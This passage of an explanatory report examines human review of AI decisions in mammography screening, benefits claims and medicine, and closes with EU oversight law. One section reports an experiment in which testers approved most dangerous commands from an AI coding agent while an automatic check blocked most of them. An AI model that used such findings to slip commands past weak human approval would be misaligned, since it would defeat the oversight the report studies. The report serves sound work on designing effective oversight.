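| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The trial mainly aimed to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20 percent higher with AI, and it succeeded. The observed rate was 12 percent lower, but the plausible range runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the trial doesn't establish a reduction.

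The rise in sensitivity, meaning the share of all known cancers that screening found, also needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers, based on the published rates. Many of the other additional cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

The trial is strong evidence that a hospital can cut readings by 44 percent this way without finding fewer cancers. It is weaker evidence that the choice of cases caused the extra detections, because the AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher. Radiologists were also told to recall women in the top 1 percent unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Since at least one radiologist read every mammogram, the trial doesn't show that hospitals can leave low-scoring ones unread. Radiologists did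 all the readings at one centre, and most of the 16 had years of experience.

Other trials divide the work differently. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists for every woman. AI and the remaining radiologist found about as many cancers as two radiologists would, or more. The review advises against using its own pooled figure for such trials, because they were designed to answer different questions.

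### Normal tags and a safety net in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. PRAIM is larger than MASAI but did not assign women at random. The software tagged 56.7 percent of examinations as normal, though radiologists still read them. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the software rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted them to look again.

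The safety net uses AI to check a radiologist's assessment. In the AI group, it raised alerts on 2,233 examinations that a radiologist had first judged unsuspicious. Radiologists changed their minds on 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the other radiologist might have caught some. They don't yet know how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for women who had cancer.

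After adjustment, AI-supported reading in PRAIM found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without AI, and recalled slightly fewer women. The unadjusted detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Radiologists chose which viewer to use for each examination, and some used the AI viewer for examinations it had tagged normal and another viewer for the rest, which left more cancers in the comparison group. The adjustment is reasonable, but more than half of the reported gain in detection depends on it, so PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI.

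Its figures on the normal tags are useful for deciding which examinations a person should read. Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 women whose examinations had a normal tag and found 20 cancers among them. That is about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with 7 for the AI group as a whole. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI, and recalls 15 percent lower.

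That calculation leaves out cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed. The radiologists found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 normal-tagged examinations in the AI group and 2.3 in the comparison group. The tag may have made them less careful, but this is uncertain because there were only 45 cancers in total and the groups differed in other ways.

### When reviewers run out of time

Suppose an office receives 1,000 cases a day and escalates 25 percent of them, and each escalated case takes six minutes to review. The reviews take 25 hours a day. Four reviewers who each spend six hours a day on cases provide 24 hours, so ten cases are left over every day and the backlog reaches 200 after 20 working days.

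Having exactly enough reviewers for an average day doesn't solve the problem either, because cases arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrivals, the average wait is

share of time busy / (1 − share of time busy) × average review time.

With six-minute reviews, cases wait an average of 24 minutes for a reviewer who is busy 80 percent of the time, and 114 minutes for one who is busy 95 percent of the time.

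An office short of time should review the cases where each minute of review prevents the most errors. These are often not the cases with the lowest confidence. Suppose its 250 escalated cases are of three kinds, and reviewing them all would take 1,500 minutes, but it has only 500.

| Kind of case | Cases | Machine right | Reviewer right | Minutes each | Errors avoided in 500 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
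| Illegible documents | 100 | 60% | 62% | 5 | 2 |
| Unusual but clear | 100 | 85% | 97% | 5 | 12 |
| Foreign payslips | 50 | 80% | 98% | 10 | 9 |

An office that reviews the lowest-confidence cases first spends all day on illegible documents and prevents two errors. It would prevent nine by starting with foreign payslips, where review prevents the most errors per case. Ranking cases by errors prevented per minute of review puts clear but unusual ones first. If some errors cost more than others, the office should rank cases by money saved per minute instead.

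The leftover cases still need an outcome. If the system simply acts on them, the office has lowered its threshold without deciding to. The office could instead pay some claimants provisionally or ask for a better copy of an illegible document.

### A threshold that moves with the queue

Saketos and colleagues, whose method learns a threshold from experts' answers, also work out how the best threshold depends on the queue. Their rule is

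threshold = 1 − M/E,

where E is the cost of an error and M is the full cost of adding one more case to the queue. This is Chow's rule with a different price for a review, because M includes delay as well as the expert's time.

Suppose one reviewer spends six minutes on each urgent claim, each hour a claim waits costs €5, and no more claims arrive that day. As before, a review costs €10 and an error costs €200. A new claim then adds €0.50 in delay costs for its own review and €0.50 for each claim ahead of it.

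| Claims already waiting | Cost of delay | Full cost of escalating | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €0.50 | €10.50 | 0.95 |
| 39 | €20 | €30 | 0.85 |
| 99 | €50 | €60 | 0.70 |

The full rule also counts the delay to claims that arrive later. In a test on medical questions, counting this delay made no difference when experts could finish each question before the next arrived, but it mattered a lot when they were slower.

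A moving threshold reduces total cost but treats identical claims differently. A claim with a confidence of 0.80 goes to a reviewer on a quiet morning but gets an automatic decision on a busy afternoon. The model also has a maximum queue length, and once the queue is full, the system has to decide every case itself, however low the confidence. A benefits office should not copy that rule, but could set a minimum threshold that applies however long the queue is, especially for refusals, and let less urgent work such as letter filing wait.

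### Several experts

Most offices have more than one reviewer, and they differ in skill and cost. Since 2023, researchers have extended "learning to defer" to cover several experts, with the system choosing the one with the lowest total of expected errors and fee. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that the earlier training formulas don't guarantee finding a perfect assignment of cases, even when the model could represent one.

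Training such a system can itself take a lot of experts' time, because the usual method needs every expert's answer on every old case, or 5,000 decisions for five officers and 1,000 claims. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that asks at most one expert about each case and concentrates on the cases where the possible assignment rules disagree most. In the paper's experiments, this matched the accuracy of the usual method with less than 40 percent of the expert queries. The method still requires the right answer to every old case, and a benefits office often doesn't have those answers.

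The best expert can also depend on what information comes with the case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses the expert and the information together. Suppose a review costs €10, a call to the employer costs €6 and an error costs €200.

| | Error rate | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Officer A, file only | 8% | €26 |
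| Officer A, with the call | 7% | €30 |
| Officer B, file only | 12% | €34 |
| Officer B, with the call | 2% | €20 |

Officer A decides better from the file alone, but Officer B makes far better use of the call, perhaps because B knows payroll rules well. A system that picked the better officer before considering the call would choose A without the call and pay €6 more per claim than with B and the call. Montreuil and colleagues prove that a natural way to train the two choices, multiplying their losses, can make the system pick the wrong expert because of an expensive option that nobody would use.

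### Combining what the person and the machine know

All these methods assign the whole decision to either a person or the machine. Pugnana and colleagues (October 2025) argue that this can waste information that the two have between them, as in their example where each has one of two necessary facts. Their alternative, Learning to Ask, uses a standard model that decides from the file alone and an "enriched" model that also takes input from a person. A selector chooses which model handles each case, within a limit on how often a person may be asked.

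How much this helps depends on what the person is allowed to contribute. Suppose the machine and an officer are each right on 70 percent of yes-or-no claims and their errors are independent. They agree on 58 percent of claims and are right on 84 percent of those. On the other 42 percent, one of them is wrong, but the verdicts don't show which. Whichever of them has the final say, 70 percent of all decisions are still right. The office can compare the verdicts to see which claims need more work, but to get more of those claims right it needs further information, such as how sure the machine and the officer each are and why.

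The main test by Pugnana and colleagues on real medical data fits this. It used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each checked for four conditions by at least three doctors. The enriched model did no better than learning to defer when it received only a simulated doctor's verdict of healthy or not, but was up to about 5 percent more accurate when it received the share of doctors who had reported each condition. That gain came with the doctor's input on 90 percent of the X-rays, and the model outperformed both the doctor alone and the machine alone only with input on at least 95 percent.

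The comparison also favours the new method because those shares combine the opinions of three or more doctors, while the verdict simulates one doctor's opinion. Some of the gain may therefore come from consulting more doctors rather than asking a better question. The experiment did not test what one doctor's estimate of uncertainty would add.

In the benefits office, an officer who phones an employer could enter the confirmed income for March instead of just "grant". The system could then apply the rules to that figure and the rest of the file. If the officer enters only "grant", the system cannot check whether they considered a second job mentioned on page 40.

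## Design the human review so that it catches errors

Review makes decisions more accurate only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose the system is wrong in a share e of cases. If reviewers correct a share d of those errors and overturn a share f of the right answers, review improves on the system alone when

d × e > f × (1 − e).

Reviewers can become more accurate with an AI system's help and still be less accurate than the system alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 questions about skin disease, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, but the AI alone was right on 87.5 percent, judging from the published counts.

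| | AI right (644 answers) | AI wrong (92 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Doctor's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

Compared with accepting every AI answer, the doctors' review removed 31 errors and added 67. The doctors corrected 34 percent of the AI's errors and rejected 10 percent of its right answers, so d is 0.34 and f is 0.10. At those rates, review reduces errors only where the system is wrong more than about 24 percent of the time. This is a reason to send people only the doubtful cases, although the rates would probably change on harder cases.

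### Wrong advice and withheld advice

Automation bias is one reason people miss machine errors. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who explained over-reliance on machines in aviation, medicine and the military as a problem of attention. An officer with forty files waiting will give less attention to one that already has an answer.

A threshold seems to avoid this, because the system can withhold its doubtful answers and leave the reviewer to decide alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people then decide as well as they would without AI. The researchers gave 259 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, several of these or none. Each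 disease needed a different treatment.

Every clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. A randomly chosen group of 125 clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the harmful predictions. The message also replaced a few correct predictions, to imitate an imperfect filter. These are the results for the diseases with harmful predictions.

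| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. Some clinicians may have read the message as "no disease", even though each had confirmed beforehand that it expressed no opinion. They may also have thought more readily of the diseases the AI did comment on. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the drop.

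The 78 clinicians who had used decision-support tools before did as well with the message as without AI. They were also older and more likely to be physicians, so their experience may not explain this.

In an earlier experiment, telling people that the AI had deferred helped them. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether wildlife photographs contained an animal. The AI had deferred on all 80 photographs, but the researchers told them so for only half. The two figures in this table are approximations derived from the published averages.

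| | AI's answer hidden | AI's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the AI deferred | 58.4% right | about 56.5% right |
| Told that the AI deferred | 61.9% right | about 59% right |

Bondi and colleagues suggest that people looked harder when they knew a photograph was difficult. Each photograph also involved only one question, so nobody could see answers to some questions and mistake a missing answer to another for a "no".

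When reviewers saw the AI's answer but weren't told that the AI had deferred, their accuracy rose by 5.1 points on photographs the AI got right and fell by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. The researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half. If the two effects stayed the same size, showing the answer would help once the AI was right on more than 63 percent of deferred cases. It was right on about 58 percent of all the photographs it deferred, so hiding the answer would still have been slightly better.

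The benefits office should therefore tell officers that a case is doubtful and explain what the doubt means. For example, "The file contains no evidence either way about a second job" is harder to misread than "Second job: not determined", which an officer could easily take to mean that there is no second job.

### Approval fatigue

People also stop paying attention when they have to approve too many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests.

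That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, though the testers who got that far may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

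An automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it let through, so also asking a person to approve every command would have added almost nothing.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most approval requests with its own automatic check. The testers also had nothing to lose, because they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. People protecting real files might do better, but they would have to improve greatly to match the automatic check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

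### Too little time, practice or power

Time pressure can make errors worse without making them more frequent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) asked pathology experts to estimate a percentage from tissue samples, with and without AI advice. In 560 assessments with advice, experts switched to the AI's side of a 25 percent cut-off 67 times. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Under time pressure, the rate of harmful switches stayed at about 7 percent, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth.

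Reviewers also lose practice when a system takes over the routine work. An officer who sees only difficult claims may forget what an ordinary file looks like, and a new officer may never learn. Every officer should take a turn at random audits, because they include ordinary claims.

Some reviewers are responsible for a result they can hardly change. The operator in Tempe was supposed to stop a car that alerted her a fraction of a second before impact. An officer reviewing files may be able to approve a refusal with one click but need a written justification and a supervisor's signature to reverse it. With a target of 60 files a day, that officer will reverse very few. Approving and reversing should take about the same effort, and time spent on a reversal should not count against the officer.

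### When reviewers do catch errors

Reviewers are much better at catching errors when they have their own evidence or can see that the system's evidence is weak. Bondi and colleagues cite a study in which De-Arteaga and others examined staff who screened calls to a child-protection hotline. A risk score changed the staff's decisions, but they still recognised many of its mistakes.

In the skin-disease study, doctors were more likely to reject wrong AI advice when its sources didn't seem to support it. In 48 cases, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to.

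Chanda and colleagues conclude that citations can make wrong advice more persuasive. Their experiment doesn't quite establish that, because the numbers are small and doctors who already doubted their own answer may have judged the sources more generously. But the pattern is a good reason to give reviewers the evidence against an answer as well as for it.

How often people object also depends on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code's users rejected 39 percent of the plans it proposed, but 3 percent of its requests to run a command. The two rates don't measure the same thing, because plans come up less often and leave more room for preference. Still, people do read and object when a request gives them something to judge.

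### The handover on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on an Air France Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The speed readings disagreed and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was on a rest break, so two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand, at night and at high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

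The speed readings disagreed for only about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

Pilots of the 737 MAX can fly safely after MCAS switches itself off, but when the autopilot disconnected on Air France 447, the crew faced an urgent task with little explanation. French investigators found that the flight computers had detected the inconsistent speeds but the cockpit displays did not show this clearly. The co-pilots had also never been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings.

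The stall warning added to the confusion. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated the data as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled. When a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the data became valid and the warning started again. Pilots could easily take the silence to mean that the aircraft wasn't stalled, rather than that the computers had no valid data, much as clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient had no disease.

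A system that hands an urgent task to a person should keep the situation stable while that person works out what is wrong. The car in Tempe could have done this by slowing down.

### What the reviewer should receive

A handover should let the reviewer start on the difficult part immediately. Here is an example for a claim where the payslip and the tax record conflict.

| Item | What the officer reads |
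|---|---|
| Decision needed | Was the claimant's income in March below €1,500? |
| Missing or in conflict | The payslip shows €1,420 and the tax record €1,610, both for March and before tax |
| Already tried | A letter to the claimant on 3 April, with no reply. Nobody has called the employer |
| Evidence | Both documents, open at the right line, and page 40 of the file, which mentions a second job |
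| Deadline | 24 April, a week before the rent is due |
| Default if nobody decides | Pay provisionally and look at the claim again in May |

The first line is a question about a fact, because "Approve refusal?" would steer the officer towards the system's answer, and a click on "yes" would not show whether they had looked at the tax record. The third line is an instruction to phone the employer instead of writing to the claimant again. The last two show how long the officer has and what a delay would cause.

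A confidence score alone adds little to this. Health Education England's *Aspects of clinical reasoning and decision making (CRDM)* points out that doctors often know how reliable a laboratory test is, because its error rate is much the same across broad groups of patients. But an AI system's error rate can depend on features of the case that nobody has identified. The officer would learn more from a record of similar cases, such as "in 60 past conflicts like this one, the payslip was right 35 times".

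Reviewers still need the documents when the system explains its reasoning. *AI Consilium* (2026), a test of language models that give medical second opinions, describes an earlier experiment by Jabbour in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate. Pictures explaining the advice did not remove the effect.

### Before, after or not at all

An officer who sees the system's answer first may look only for reasons to agree with it. Deciding before seeing the answer forces the officer to read the file, and the office can use these first decisions to track how accurate officers are without help. This takes more time because the officer has to work through every file in full.

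Reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's answer can still be swayed by wrong advice. All the doctors in the skin-disease study committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and they still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong. The order may also matter less than it seems. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors made better diagnoses with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Doctors working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

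An office can also choose case by case whether to show the answer at all. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, call this selective disclosure and base it on the value of information:

value of showing = chance of a reviewer error without the answer − chance of an error with it.

They prove that the best policy is to show the answer only where this value is positive. If the office can show only some answers, it should choose those with the highest values. To estimate these values, it needs past cases that some officers decided with the system's answer and others decided without it. Suppose it finds these error rates.

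| Kind of claim | Without the answer | With the answer | Value of showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign payslips | 20% | 8% | 12 points |
| Ordinary wages | 4% | 3% | 1 point |
| Irregular deposits | 10% | 16% | −6 points |

The office should show the system's answer for the first two kinds and hide it for the third, where the system mistakes casual workers' pay for undeclared income. A rule that showed the answer on the most difficult claims could show it when it should be hidden, because a claim that is hard for the officer can also be hard for the system.

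The same thing happened in a test on past decisions about fraudulent emails. People were right 79 percent of the time without the AI's answer and 76 percent of the time when they always saw it. Accuracy rose to 81 percent when a learned policy showed the answer for about 30 percent of emails, but a policy based on uncertainty never did better than showing no answers. The AI's answers were more useful on blurred photographs, where accuracy was 77 percent without them and 85 percent when people saw them all. The learned policy raised it to 86 percent by showing answers for about 90 percent of the photographs.

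The gains were smaller when Giacchetta and colleagues tried the policy on 545 new participants. Some saw the AI's answer when the policy called for it, and others chose when to ask. The first group was right more often on photographs (80 against 77 percent) but not on emails (82 against 83 percent). On emails, participants followed 96 percent of the advice they had asked for but only 85 percent of the advice the policy showed them. If the first group had always followed that advice, they would have been right 85 percent of the time.

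None of these studies directly settles whether a benefits officer should see the system's answer before deciding. For refusals, where errors do the most harm, it seems sensible for officers to record their own decision first, then see the system's answer only on the kinds of claim where it has helped. If the officer and the system still disagree, a second officer can decide. The extra time is harder to justify for routine payments.

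### Measure reviewers with planted errors

The office can find out how many errors its officers catch by planting cases with known answers among their normal work. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Anthropic's experiment used the same method, with one dangerous command per tester.

The office would take old claims whose correct outcome it has confirmed, change the names and attach a proposed decision to each. Only half the proposals should be wrong, because if all of them were, an officer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The errors should resemble those the system makes, such as a missed second job or a payslip from the wrong month. The software must also keep the planted claims from triggering payments or letters.

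Suppose officers correct 70 of 100 wrong proposals and overturn 5 of 100 right ones. Then d is 0.70 and f is 0.05, so by the formula at the start of this section, review improves accuracy wherever the system is wrong more than about 7 percent of the time. The value of d also gives an estimate of how many real errors officers miss. If they corrected 140 real errors over the same period, the true total was probably about 200, and about 60 got through. This estimate assumes the planted errors were as hard to spot as the real ones.

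The figures are much less reliable for individuals. If a team corrects 70 of 100 errors, its true rate could plausibly be from 60 to 79 percent. For an officer who corrects 14 of 20, also 70 percent, the plausible range is 46 to 88 percent. An office that ranked or punished staff on such numbers would mostly be judging them on luck, and would encourage officers to overturn right answers to be safe.

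Planted files should be rare enough that officers don't start to expect them. An office with 250 reviews a day could plant five and have 200 results after 40 working days. It should spread them over the day, because officers may miss far more errors after their fiftieth file. The office should tell staff that some files are tests, but not which ones. It can then use the measured accuracy in its calculations, whereas READY had to assume that reviewers were right 90 percent of the time.

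### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The compliance guide *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* notes that organisations using such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

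When a system identifies people by their faces or other physical features from a distance, at least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities from this rule if they consider it disproportionate.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include decisions on public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Its preamble, published on EUR-Lex, cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons.

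Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

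An organisation can't always avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to someone else. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. But a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to the judgment (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2023).

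According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to explain the refusal properly, because SCHUFA could have said that it made no decision, and the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also read Article 22 as a ban in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

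The case involved a score that one company sent to another, which differs from a benefits office whose officers approve 97 percent of a system's proposals. The approval rate alone would not prove that the system makes the decisions. But if the officers also missed most planted errors, the office would struggle to argue that people were deciding.

A proposal to weaken Article 22 has so far not become law. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a compromise draft among member states dropped the proposal. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the governments agreed their position on the wider reform on 21 October 2026, but that position does not change the law by itself.

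### Does the law trust reviewers too much?

Critics say these rules treat a human overseer as a safeguard without requiring evidence that the person catches errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act puts too much responsibility on the companies that make AI systems and neglects how design and working conditions cause automation bias. It also suggests that a duty to make people aware of a bias may be unenforceable.

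The experiments support the critics who doubt that awareness is enough to prevent errors. Jabbour's clinicians confirmed in advance that a withheld prediction did not count as an opinion, and they still missed more treatments. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and 86 percent approved the dangerous command. A training course that warns reviewers about automation bias is unlikely to achieve much more.

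Defenders can reply that, beyond awareness, the Act requires oversight to be effective and gives overseers the authority to reverse a decision, a power many reviewers now lack. Besides detecting errors, reviewers can also act on what people tell them. If a claimant tells an officer that her employer has corrected the payslip, the officer can act on that even if they would never have spotted the mistake alone.

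This is a good argument for giving every claimant access to someone who can change the decision, but not for relying on that person to catch errors nobody has complained about. An office should claim that its officers catch such errors only if it has measured how often they do. If they correct 30 percent of planted errors, the office needs another safeguard for the other 70 percent, such as an automatic check of the documents or a rule against sending a refusal while a fact is missing.
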